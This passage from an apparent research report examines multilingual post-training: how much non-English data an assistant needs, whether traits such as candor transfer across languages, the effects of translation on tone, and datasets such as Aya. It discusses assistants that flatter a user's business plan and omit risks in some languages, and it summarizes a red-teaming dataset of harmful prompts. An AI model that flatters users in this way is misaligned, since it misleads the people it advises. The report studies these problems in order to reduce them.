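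The explanation also implies that tuning can only draw on abilities the model already has. Llama 2's pretraining data contained little Greek, Hindi or Icelandic. After tuning, its replies in these languages passed language-identification software but were mostly nonsense, and adding more tuning languages didn't help. Kew and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version did much better, often performing as well in other languages as in English, but its answers in these three remained poor.

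With the right training settings, a developer may not need any multilingual instruction data. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) took models tuned only on English data and tested them in French, Portuguese and Russian. According to Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, it showed that such models can respond in other languages if the developer carefully chooses the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

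### What a fixed budget buys

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on English alone or spread it over several languages. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) compared these options using Alpaca, a set of 52,000 requests with responses generated by a language model, which they machine-translated into eight other languages. They tuned one model on the English set and another on a random sample of the same size from all nine languages, so both used the same budget. For comparison, they also tuned a separate model for each language and a single model on all the data.

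GPT-3.5 scored answers to 50 requests that native speakers had translated. The English-only models did reasonably well in Spanish and French but usually did very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The models trained on the mixed sample were much more dependable across all six test languages, and sometimes matched a separate model trained for a single language. Training on all the data took about nine times as much computation and gave only slightly better results. In Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the training data, models trained on the smaller mixed sample did better than those trained on the full set, perhaps because the full set had fitted the models too closely to its nine languages.

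These results support spreading a fixed budget over several languages. But the mixed sample contained almost 5,800 examples per language, so they don't show that 40 would have been enough. The training method mattered as well. With LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small number of added weights, models tuned on one language beat the model tuned on the mixed sample in only two of 30 comparisons. When Chen and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the single-language models were generally better.

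Adding training examples in other languages doesn't have to lower a model's English score if the English examples stay in place. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 training runs on math problems and on calling software tools, in which each new language got a full translated copy of the English data. Adding one language to English improved accuracy in English in 75% of comparisons, in the added language in 87.5%, and in languages outside the training set in 74.4%. Some of this gain may come from training on twice as many examples. With up to ten languages, the only clear decline was in a very small model on tool calling. *Centurio* (2025) likewise found little harm to languages already in the training set when it extended models that process images and text to 100 languages.

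### Where more data helps

Tuning on more than four languages can still improve a model. Ji and Chen tuned 52 versions of BLOOM, starting with English alone and adding one language at a time. On two of three tests of commonsense reasoning, average accuracy kept rising well beyond a handful of languages, with diminishing returns, while on the third it fluctuated. Accuracy fell on all three tests when they added Korean, although nothing in the training records looked wrong.

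This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to. The tests had fixed answers, and Kew and colleagues found that multilingual tuning made little difference on such tasks but helped a lot in open conversation. Ji and Chen also added nearly all the languages in alphabetical order, each with about 65,000 examples, so it is hard to separate the effect of having more languages from that of which ones came first. Their results do confirm that pretraining matters. Quechua was absent from both the pretraining and the tuning data, and accuracy in it stayed close to the untuned model's however many other languages they added.

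The number of examples a language needs depends on the task and the model. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, kept 10,000 English examples fixed and added up to 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They used two sizes of Aya 23, a multilingual model family, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had less multilingual pretraining. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5, with a 1 for any reply in the wrong language. The table gives average ratings by the number of examples in each of the four added languages, which did not include Arabic.

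| Model | Test language | No examples | 200 | 400 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 35B | English | 4.58 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.49 |
| Aya 35B | Chinese | 3.77 | 3.98 | 4.03 | 3.96 |
| Aya 35B | Arabic | 4.20 | 4.26 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
| Aya 7B | English | 4.19 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
| Aya 7B | Chinese | 3.10 | 3.39 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| Aya 7B | Arabic | 3.31 | 3.38 | 3.63 | 3.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 4.05 | 4.15 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
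| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 2.21 | 2.65 | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 1.44 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 1.71 |

A few hundred examples per language improved instruction following about as much as 5,000 did. The larger Aya model needed hardly any, because it was nearly as good after training on English alone. Llama's Arabic stayed very poor even after 20,000 examples across the four added languages. Differences of a few tenths mean little, since Llama's Arabic rating rose to 1.92 at one amount of data and fell back to 1.42 at the next.

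The small Aya model needed about 13 times as much multilingual data to reach its best results in math as it did in instruction following. When models trained on one task at a time, adding data did not close the gap between languages in the training set and those outside it in any of the study's three tasks, which were math, instruction following and summarizing.

Some languages need examples of their own. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared including a language in a varied training set with leaving it out. When the set had six or nine other languages, widely used languages such as Spanish and Japanese did at least as well without their own examples. With nine other languages in the set, low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili did as well without their own examples as with them in only 62.5% of cases, and never did better. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that Spanish and French examples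 did little for instruction following in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

The strongest challenge to the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining text was only about 42% English, so it should have been well prepared for other European languages. Even so, tuning on about 64,000 examples per language gave better results overall than tuning on 1,030 from the same source. This finding is more about the total amount of tuning data than each language's share of it, but it shows that multilingual pretraining alone doesn't guarantee that a small tuning set will be enough.

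A few hundred varied examples are probably enough to get competent answers from a large model in a widely used language. Small models and low-resource languages will probably need more, and may need better pretraining first.

### Whether the result extends to character

The superficial alignment hypothesis offers some reason for optimism about character. If tuning mainly selects among styles a model learned in pretraining, a few examples should be enough to set an assistant's manner. A model pretrained on plenty of Hindi text, including harsh reviews as well as compliments, can presumably write candid feedback in Hindi. A handful of Hindi examples might be enough to teach it to be as candid with Hindi speakers as the assistant in its English examples.

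An untuned model's existing habits interfere more with candor than with answering requests. Its main alternative to answering a request is to continue the text, which is equally unhelpful in every language, so training against it in English also helps in Hindi. Habits of praise and criticism are more specific to a language. If most of the feedback in a model's Hindi training text dwells on the good points, the model has learned to continue Hindi feedback that way, and the candid examples have to outweigh what it learned. The number of examples needed is unknown. It could be a few dozen if the model treats the assistant as one speaker in all languages, or many thousands if it treats each language as a separate setting.

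A trait such as candor also has fewer chances to appear in the data, because every example in an instruction set shows the assistant following an instruction, but only some call for candor. Suppose one request in 20 asks for an opinion on the user's own work. Forty random examples would then include about two such requests, and if they cover 11 languages, at least nine of those languages would have none. If Hindi were one of them, the assistant's candor with the Hindi speaker who plans to deliver lunches by subscription would depend entirely on transfer from English or from whichever languages had those two requests.

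Developers can correct for this by choosing examples that show the trait. Forty replies that point out a serious flaw in someone's plan would probably teach more candor than 400 about keeping dogs hydrated, so the number of examples that show the trait is more useful to count than the total. *PersonaFactory* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that content matters. It built two cross-lingual training sets from the same English requests and user personas. One paired translated requests with replies written without reference to the user, and the other paired requests in each persona's style with replies written for that user. The model trained on the second set scored 7.3 points higher on a test of multilingual instruction following, though it scored lower in math and the comparison used a single training run.

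That project aimed to make replies suit the user, which is different from giving the assistant a stable character. In a separate comparison, the formality of replies matched the user's more closely with the project's data (a correlation of 0.463) than with the original data (0.378). If speakers of one language write more formally than speakers of another, such training could widen the difference in the assistant's manner between the two languages.

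We can't tell from the scores in these experiments whether character transferred along with skill. In the test by Shaham and colleagues, the judge chose the better of two answers and gave no reasons. A model that praises the lunch business in Hindi and one that warns about the savings could each win about half of their comparisons, and both would score 50. The judge's overall preference leveled off after 40 examples, but candor might have stopped improving earlier, kept improving with more data, or never changed at all.

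Anthropic measured the values Claude expresses and found that they shift between Hindi and English. This happens even though Claude's post-training presumably includes far more than 40 examples in languages other than English, and Claude is a much more capable model than Aya 35B, which followed instructions in several languages well after English training alone. This isn't a fair test of the small-data result, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of those examples displayed the intended character. But it makes it unlikely that competence in a language is enough to give an assistant the same character it has in other languages.

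Evidence from other models is only correlational. *Found in Translation* (2025) measured how consistent models' replies were across languages, including in a scenario that called for empathy, which is closer to character than arithmetic is. In that scenario, GPT-4o scored 0.82 and the best open-weight model, from the Aya family, scored 0.67. Models were generally more consistent in languages in their training data. But those languages also tend to have more text elsewhere, so the correlation doesn't show whether adding examples in a language would make replies more consistent, or how many examples it would take.

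### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the share of multilingual data in post-training and measured the assistant's character in each language. In the nearest study, *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) examined how fine-tuning on data from different languages and sources changes the cultural values a model encodes for each language. They had reason to expect values to spread between languages, because multilingual models share much of what they learn. These values overlap with character, but they don't cover how an assistant treats the person it is talking to, such as whether it admits a mistake or softens a criticism.

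The experiment would modestly extend Shaham and colleagues' work. A developer could prepare English examples in which the assistant is candid about weak plans, then train otherwise identical models with 0, 40, 400 and 4,000 of those examples in other languages. Each model would get the same requests for feedback in every language, including some left out of training. Native speakers would record whether each reply makes the main risk clear to a reader. A parallel series with ordinary examples in the other languages would show whether the examples need to display candor or whether any text in those languages helps.

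If candor in Hindi rose sharply with the first 40 examples and then leveled off, character would resemble instruction following, and a developer could cover many languages with a few examples in each. If candor kept rising with more Hindi examples, and examples in other languages helped little, the developer would need a substantial set for each language it cared about.

Such a test would have to distinguish a change in character from random variation. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that models' answers to questions about values varied considerably with the wording of the prompt, even in English, and were less self-consistent than people's survey answers. It warns that an apparent improvement in cultural alignment may only mean that the answers have become less erratic. An apparent improvement in candor could have the same explanation, so the test would have to give each model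 every request several times and in several wordings.

The experiment would also have to report how candid the model is in each language, not only the difference between languages, because a model that learned to leave out the warning about the savings in both English and Hindi would show no character gap.

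## Producing the data by translation or with a model

A developer who knows how candid the assistant should be in Hindi still needs Hindi examples to train on. Most developers already have thousands of English requests with good replies, so the cheapest approach is to reuse them. The table lists four ways to do so.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
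| Translate requests and replies | English requests and replies | The same exchanges in the other language | Natural phrasing, tone, local subjects |
| Translate only the requests | English requests | Replies that a model writes directly in the other language | The approved English verdict, local subjects |
| Correct machine translations | Machine translations, bilingual editors | Corrected replies, and preference pairs | Whatever English phrasing the editors leave in |
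| Ask a model to answer as a native speaker | English requests, an instruction to take on that identity | Replies in an assumed voice | Practical detail and tact, in some models |

### Translating requests and replies

Translation usually preserves what a reply says. If the English assistant warns that the savings funding a lunch-delivery business will run out, the Hindi version will almost certainly do so too. This helps keep the assistant's character consistent, because a judgment the developer has approved once carries over to every language. A few requests don't survive translation, though. If a user asks for help with a sentence full of grammatical errors, the translator may correct them, leaving the assistant nothing to fix.

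The more general problem is translationese, which ranges from plain mistakes to subtle habits of phrasing. In an example from *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the German for "the water feels cold" would be, word for word, "The water feels itself cold." In a milder case from *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model translated a German phrase as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life". Sometimes every sentence is fine, but the text uses connecting words more often than native writing does.

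Instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to use what it already knows, so awkward phrasing in the examples might do little harm. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* tested this on eight models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. It compared native data from Aya, a project in which volunteers wrote requests and replies in their own languages, with equal numbers of Aya's English examples translated by Google Translate or the language model Command R. There were almost 4,000 examples each in Spanish and Chinese but only 423 in Russian.

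Models trained on native data usually did better on natively written tests, two of which covered Chinese culture and school subjects. They also did clearly better on one translated test, in which the model had to produce an answer from a passage. The advantage disappeared on translated math problems and translated multiple-choice questions, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have concluded that translated data works as well as native data. Translated tests contain the questions that English writers thought worth asking, and they measure little of the local knowledge that native data adds.

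The results were mixed for open-ended replies, where character is most visible. Two LLM judges scored answers to 50 native and 50 translated questions in each language. Native data helped only on the translated questions, and mainly in the scores of one judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers suspect that the judges may have been trained on translated text.

They also found that the advantage of native data over translated data grew as models got better, especially on tasks where the model writes its answer. Part of this relationship comes from how they calculated it, because they subtracted the translated-data score from the native-data score and then correlated the difference with the native-data score.

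To find out why translated data did worse, the researchers translated the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back again, which added translation flaws but kept the original subjects. Models tuned on the result did better than models tuned on translated English examples, which suggests that missing local knowledge hurts performance more than clumsy wording. Wording may well matter more for character, since an assistant's warmth or tact depends on it far more than a fact about Chinese history does. A lower learning rate closed the gap between native and translated data on structured tests, but not on tasks where the model had to write.

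Much larger amounts of translated text have a clearer effect. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small models from scratch on English text that another model had translated from 24 languages, then measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a gigabyte of training text, a model trained on native English scored 15.25 on ordinary English web pages, while the best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish, scored 20.96. The comparison favors the model trained on native English, because its training text came from the same web collection as the test pages.

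The same two models were nearly equal at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, at 75.4% and 74.4%. Training on translated text taught the rules of English almost as well as training on native text, but taught less about how people write. Kunz expects translation into smaller languages to do more harm, because models translate into English best. An assistant's pretraining data, however, includes plenty of native text, and translations are mostly added in later training.

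Li and colleagues offer evidence that the later training can still make a model's phrasing less natural. They asked three professional translators to mark translationese in 500 examples from a dataset for training translation models. The translators marked more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. When the researchers rewrote or filtered out such examples and trained two small models on the resulting data, the models translated more naturally, according to both people and automatic measures. Those models were trained to translate, so the result applies only indirectly to an assistant's replies. It does suggest that a model copies unnatural phrasing from its training examples even when it has already been trained on enough native text to write naturally.

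### What translation does to tone

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, measured how well translation preserves politeness, intimacy and formality. They trained a separate scoring model for each language on texts that native speakers had rated for these qualities, then scored each text before and after translation. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that translation perfectly preserved how the texts compared with one another. Google Translate did best of the six systems they tested, with an average correlation of 0.58.

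Translation also reduced the variation in politeness. On a scale from 0 to 1, texts by native Japanese speakers had a standard deviation of 0.20, while English texts translated into Japanese had one of 0.09. In Chinese it fell from 0.20 to 0.13, and in Spanish from 0.23 to 0.17. Some of this could come from the scoring models, which were trained on native text and may give middling scores to unfamiliar phrasing, but that probably doesn't explain all of the drop in Japanese, which was more than half. If an assistant's English examples are playful in one place and stern in another, their Japanese translations may all sound about equally polite, and an assistant trained on them would learn a blander character.

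A developer is unlikely to notice this loss of style from the usual quality checks. Two standard automatic measures of translation quality agreed closely with each other, but neither gave higher scores to translations that preserved more of the style, and for some systems the scores were lower. Filtering a dataset by these scores would remove mistranslations but keep translations that had lost the original's style.

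Better instructions help to some extent. Asking the model to preserve the style raised the correlation for politeness in translations into Japanese from 0.39 to 0.55. Havaldar and colleagues raised it to 0.70 by also showing the model five native Japanese texts in a similar style. Intimacy was harder to preserve. In translations into Chinese, the same two steps raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.37 and then to 0.39.

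Forms of address show why tone is so easy to lose. In one example from Havaldar and colleagues, an American student politely calls her professor by his first name. A faithful Japanese translation reads as slightly rude, because Japanese students don't usually do that. German adds a choice that English doesn't have, between the informal *du*, for friends, family and children, and the formal *Sie*, for strangers and most business. Suppose the English assistant gives a warm reply about the lunch business:

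| English reply | Word-for-word German | Natural German with *du* | Natural German with *Sie* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'd love to see this work, | Ich würde es lieben, das funktionieren zu sehen, | Ich würde mich riesig freuen, wenn das klappt, | Ich würde mich sehr freuen, wenn Ihr Plan aufgeht, |
| but I'm a bit worried about your savings. | aber ich bin ein bisschen besorgt über Ihre Ersparnisse. | aber deine Ersparnisse machen mir Sorgen. | aber Ihre Ersparnisse machen mir Sorgen. |
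| They'll probably run out before you have enough customers. | Sie werden wahrscheinlich auslaufen, bevor Sie genug Kunden haben. | Die sind wahrscheinlich weg, bevor du genug Kunden hast. | Sie dürften aufgebraucht sein, bevor Sie genug Kunden haben. |

In German, an assistant sounds like a friend if it uses *du* and like a friendly adviser if it uses *Sie*. Either could suit the intended character, but English "you" doesn't show the translator which one the developer wants. A pipeline that translates each text separately may also choose differently each time. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* translated requests and replies separately, and in German this could easily pair a *du* request with a *Sie* reply. An assistant trained on thousands of such pairs would not address people consistently.

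The hedge in the middle row also needs care. English speakers often say "a bit worried" when they are very worried, but a German reader may take *ein bisschen* literally and think the problem is small. Both natural versions therefore leave out *ein bisschen*. They keep the doubt expressed by "probably", one with *wahrscheinlich* and the other with the verb *dürften*. A translator who works sentence by sentence and doesn't know that the reader needs to be alarmed about the savings has no reason to leave out the hedge.

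Humor seems to translate worst, though Havaldar and colleagues didn't test it. An assistant writing in English might tell someone starting a lunch business not to bite off more than they can chew. A literal German translation can be understood, but it isn't a set phrase, so the joke becomes odd advice about eating.

### Translating only the requests

A developer can translate only the requests and have a model answer them in the target language. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* mentions a 2023 dataset whose makers did this with a GPT model to avoid translationese. The requests still reflect the concerns of English speakers, but the replies are not translated from English.

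Text that a model writes directly in a language may still read like a translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on human writing to tell native from translated text by features such as sentence length, pronouns and the order of parts of speech. On human writing, the classifiers were over 99% accurate in German, Spanish, Greek and English, and 87.5% accurate in Pashto, which has far less text online. The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write directly in each language, producing encyclopedia entries in Pashto and speeches in the style of the European Parliament in the other languages.

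The classifiers found signs of translation in the models' writing in every language, with more outside English. Nobody had translated the English text, so part of what the classifiers detect must be the general style of language models. The additional signs in the other languages are better evidence of an English influence. Parliamentary speeches also differ greatly from advice about a business plan.

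Nakai and colleagues looked for that influence in grammar. Their benchmark, CALQUE, has 5,583 pairs of sentences in seven languages. One sentence in each pair uses a native speaker's phrasing, and the other borrows a construction from another language. For example, French speakers say *Je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello", while *Je joue le violoncelle* borrows the English construction. A model fails a pair if it gives the borrowed version the higher probability, after adjustment for sentence length and word frequency.

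Before instruction tuning, Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google, failed 5.1% of the English pairs, 18.7% of the French, 37.8% of the German, 45.9% of the Japanese and 57.4% of the Portuguese. Larger models did little better than small ones. Swallow, an English-centered model with extra training on Japanese, still failed 37.8% of the Japanese pairs. In a separate test in Japanese, models were also worse at rejecting constructions borrowed from English than ones borrowed from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese.

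These rates overstate how often a reader would stumble. Some of the borrowed sentences are only less usual, and a model that ranks two given sentences wrongly might never write the worse one. The measure also gives odd results for some tuned models. After instruction tuning, the same Gemma model failed 29.3% of the English pairs, though its English can hardly have become that much worse. Among untuned models, however, the difference between English and the other languages is large and consistent. Nakai and colleagues can't say how much of it comes from translated text in the models' pretraining data.

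When a model writes the Hindi replies, they take on its character in Hindi, which is a bigger problem for character than odd grammar. If the model tends to praise business plans in Hindi and leave out the risks, the new examples will do the same, and the training data will contain the same gap between its English and Hindi character that the developer wants to close. Translated replies avoid this problem because their judgments come from the English originals.

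It would make sense to combine the two methods by giving the model a translated reply and asking it to rewrite the text naturally without changing the conclusion. Li and colleagues found that a second pass like this works better than asking for natural style at the outset. When they asked GPT-4 for natural language in the translation request, the share of documents with serious translationese went from 50% to 53% in one comparison. When they had it polish its own finished translations, the share fell from 43% to 25% in another. A polished reply would still need checking, since a model that tends to be encouraging in Hindi could remove the warning as it polishes.

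### Having people correct machine translations

A bilingual editor can make the same repairs with more judgment. Each correction also produces a preference pair without anyone having to rank the texts, because the edit shows which version is better. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) built their training data this way from two existing collections of corrected translations. The prompt in each pair asks for a translation of an English sentence, the editor's version is the preferred response, and the raw machine translation is the rejected one. In one German pair, the editor replaced the English word "Turncoat", which the machine had left untranslated, with *Verräter*.

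The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with a variant of DPO on 100 pairs for each of eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish, Vietnamese and German. The variant adds a term, the log-probability of the preferred text divided by that of the rejected text, which is meant to give clear preferences more weight than doubtful ones. The published formula doesn't obviously do this, because log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio falls as the preferred text becomes more likely. Still, the model favored the corrected version on new pairs more often than a model trained with ordinary DPO, by 16% on average.

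Unsurprisingly, the training separated preferred from rejected text more clearly in languages where editors had changed more. This points to a weakness of the method, because a model learns nothing from a pair whose two sides are identical. One of the paper's two sample pairs has the same German sentence on both sides because the machine translation needed no correction. As machine translation improves, more pairs will be identical unless editors also correct the tone.

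All of these prompts ask for a translation, so the data trains a model to translate well. To train an assistant, the developer would instead use the user's request as the prompt and pair the machine-translated reply with the corrected one. The editors would need instructions on forms of address, warmth and hedges. Without them, an editor could reasonably leave *ein bisschen besorgt* unchanged, since it isn't an error.

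Even careful corrections can teach a model only part of a character. An editor improves the wording of a reply but keeps its verdict, so either both replies in the pair warn about the savings or neither does. The model learns to prefer the more natural warning, but it doesn't learn to give a warning in the first place. Teaching candor would require pairs in which one reply names the risk and the other glosses over it. Correction also doesn't remove every trace of English. Valentini and colleagues cite earlier research in which machine translations still showed signs of translation after a person had edited them.

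### Asking a model to answer as a native speaker

To produce Korean data, for example, a developer can tell a model in English that it is a native Korean speaker and have it answer English requests in that role. The developer can read the answers in English and translate them later. This saves effort only if the model gives roughly the advice it would have given in Korean.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested that assumption with 600 questions from an English-language forum about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and family. Eight models answered the questions in two ways for each of 12 languages. In the first, the model was given the question in the target language, answered in that language, and then translated its answer into English. In the second, it was given the English question and answered in English in the persona of a native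 speaker of the target language. An LLM judge scored the resulting English texts, and software counted words associated with features such as hedging and positive tone.

On average, answers in the assumed role contained more positive and friendly words but less consideration for the other person's feelings and less practical guidance. In one example, a woman's boyfriend answers every complaint by saying he didn't mean it. When GPT-5.5 replied in Korean, it suggested she tell him she hopes he won't hear her feedback as an attack. When it replied in the role of a Korean speaker, it suggested she tell him to take responsibility.

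The advice also changed. When the models had to choose one kind of action, they recommended confronting the other person in 34.1% of cases in ordinary English, 32.3% in the assumed role and 28.8% in the other language. Assuming the role moved their choices only about a third of the way from English to the other language.

The averages hide large differences between models. For five of the eight models, the table shows how far each model's answers moved from its own ordinary English answers, in standardized units.

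| Model | Attention to feelings, native language | Attention to feelings, assumed role | Practical guidance, native language | Practical guidance, assumed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.26 | −0.89 | −0.34 | −1.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.38 | −0.88 | −0.75 | −1.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | −0.80 | −1.15 | −0.57 | −1.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.15 |

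For GPT-4o and the two smaller open models, the assumed role makes the advice much less substantial. The two methods hardly differ for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5's answers address feelings less when they are written in the other language. A developer can't assume that a conclusion about this method for one model holds for another.

Hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were unexpectedly rarer than in ordinary English under both methods, even for Japanese, Korean and Chinese taken together. Rathi and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese. The two studies set different tasks, and Won and Hu counted the words after translation into English, which may have removed some hedges. Claude Opus 4.6's hedging fell by 0.53 when it answered in the other language and by 0.42 when it read the question in that language but wrote its answer directly in English, so translation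 can't be the whole explanation for that model.

Won and Hu checked some of the results with a second judge, which agreed on the direction of all five differences in style. They didn't ask speakers of the 12 languages what they would advise, so a reply from a model working in Korean isn't necessarily the one a Korean speaker would want. Such a reply is still the better starting point for most of the models they tested, and a developer who prefers the English shortcut should first compare a sample of its output with replies the same model writes in Korean. Someone who reads Korean has to make that comparison, so the developer may as well also ask them which reply they would rather receive.

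## Having native speakers write and rank responses

Native speakers can write responses for a model to imitate, which gives developers natural phrasing and local knowledge for instruction tuning. They can also choose the responses they prefer from those that models have written, which gives developers preference pairs. Aya, the main community project, collected written responses, while Community Alignment, HelpSteer3-Preference, CARE and IndoPref record people's choices.

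### How volunteers built the Aya Dataset

Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, launched Aya in January 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere for AI launches open source LLM for 101 languages*. Anyone fluent in a language could join, even without AI experience. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, report that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, including 346 in India. More than two-thirds were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. The data card for the published data, Cohere For AI's *Aya Dataset*, lists demographic records for 1,456 annotators, so probably only about half of those who registered contributed to it.

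The volunteers worked for the sake of their languages rather than for money. Some became ambassadors for a language, and the group coordinated through the chat service Discord and monthly online meetings open to everyone. The organizers at first required a Discord account to sign in, but added Google accounts after learning that people in some countries couldn't or didn't use Discord. They also made the website work on phones, which 46% of users relied on. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar.

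A contributor could write a new request and response, edit an existing pair, or give a pair a thumbs up or down. The organizers encouraged contributors to draw on their own culture and history when writing new pairs. Telugu volunteers, for example, added as many poems as they could find in the *sathakam* genre, which is part of Telugu schooling. Volunteers edited pairs from older datasets, machine translations and other volunteers' contributions, including the new pairs. Others then rated the edited pairs, though the organizers can't guarantee that someone checked every entry.

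Contributors earned two points on a public leaderboard for a new pair and up to three for an edit. Halfway through the project, the organizers added a quality score based on ratings from other volunteers. The organizers also urged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

By December 2023, after eight months of collection, the volunteers had produced 204,114 pairs. They wrote 138,844 of these from scratch and edited the other 65,270, of which 43,641 were revisions of other volunteers' work. Reviewers gave a thumbs up to about 81% of the new pairs they rated, compared with about 50% for xP3, an older multilingual collection built from templates.

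Cohere For AI also released the much larger Aya Collection, with 513 million pairs. Fluent speakers wrote templates that turned 44 existing datasets into requests and responses, and a model translated 19 datasets into many more languages. People individually wrote or edited only the 204,114 pairs in the Aya Dataset, equal to about 0.04% of the collection's total, although VentureBeat describes all 513 million as annotations.

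Descriptions of Aya give different numbers of languages because they count different things. The figure of 74 comes from *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a model trained on the collection.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 182 | Languages and dialects that the website supported |
| 134 | Languages and dialects of the registered users |
| 65 | Languages with at least 50 contributions, which make up the Aya Dataset |
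| 71 | The same data, with six varieties of Arabic and two forms of Chinese counted separately |
| 74 | Languages in which contributors wrote templates for the Collection |
| 101 | Languages the organizers first planned to cover, and the number they translated datasets into |
| 114 | Languages in the Collection, apparently including dialects in the translated part |

The data from native speakers covers 65 languages. Of these, 31 are low-resource, which is unusual for a dataset written by hand.

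### Whose voice the assistant learns

Contributions were very uneven. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. Asian languages account for 58.8% of contributions and African languages for 27.4%. The median language had 15 contributors, but 12 languages had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one each. One contributor submitted 3,684 pairs in English, Somali and Arabic, and in most of them the "request" was the start of a text and the "response" was the rest of it.

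This matters more for character than for factual knowledge. Many languages require a choice between formal and informal address, as German does with *du* and *Sie*. The Aya organizers left that choice to each contributor and told those who were unsure to imagine what "voice" they would expect a language model to have. An assistant tuned on the Sindhi data would therefore learn one volunteer's idea of how an assistant talks. One tuned on the Portuguese data, which had more than 80 contributors, would learn a mixture of ideas from both Portugal and Brazil.

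The advice to write longer responses also affects character. Editing made responses 25% longer on average, and reviewers tended to approve longer pairs (a correlation of 0.27). Japanese responses were on average 31% shorter than the requests, while Yoruba responses were about 26 times as long as theirs. Some of this gap must come from differences in the requests and writing systems. But a model tuned on both sets could easily learn to be brief in Japanese and expansive in Yoruba without anyone having decided that it should. Anthropic found a similar difference in Claude, which leans towards depth in English and brevity in Arabic.

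Native writing doesn't guarantee local content either. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) went through Aya's pairs in three languages by hand, keeping those about culture and discarding general questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. They kept 1,324 of 4,909 pairs in Chinese and 600 of 3,264 in Japanese, but only 457 of 14,210 in Arabic. A developer who wants Arabic examples about Arab life would have to ask writers for them specifically.

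The Aya Dataset contains requests and responses but no preferences, so a developer can use it for instruction tuning but not directly for DPO. An edited response and its original could form a preference pair, as with the corrected translations that Pokharel and colleagues used. However, the published files don't link the two versions, and because edits usually added text, such pairs would mostly teach a model to write longer responses.

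### Local and global harms

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) hired native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts that might lead a model to cause harm, a practice known as red-teaming. The speakers wrote 7,419 prompts, translated each into English and labeled the harm as global or local.

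The prompts cover global harms, which people everywhere recognize, such as a request for help with suicide, and local harms, which take knowledge of a particular culture or history to understand. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated, and a reader needs to know that they are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. Local harms make up 34% of the prompts, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. A developer who only translated English prompts wouldn't learn how the assistant responds to the question about the Badjao.

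People wrote these prompts, but GPT-4 judged which responses were better. The researchers took 100 prompts per language, had Cohere's Command R+ model write variations on them, and collected responses from two models for GPT-4 to choose between. They mixed the resulting pairs with general preference data and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Aya model that they had already tuned on the preferred responses. The table shows the drop in the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

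| Harmful prompts in the training data | Fall for local harms | Fall for global harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% |

Local examples reduced global harms more than global examples did. If the result holds, examples from a particular culture can teach a model general caution, and a developer doesn't have to choose between the two. The result is tentative because the advantage of local examples was much smaller when the researchers used instruction tuning without DPO, and they don't explain why adding global examples to local ones made the results worse.

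GPT-4's judgments also differed from those of native speakers. In a sample of responses from the DPO model trained on both kinds of harm, GPT-4 rated 14.4% as harmful and the speakers rated 30.5%. For the original model, the figures were 30.8% and 56.7%. Training therefore cut harm roughly in half by either measure. But GPT-4 also chose the preferred responses for training, so the model learned GPT-4's threshold for harm, which was evidently more lenient than the speakers'.

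### Datasets of people's preferences

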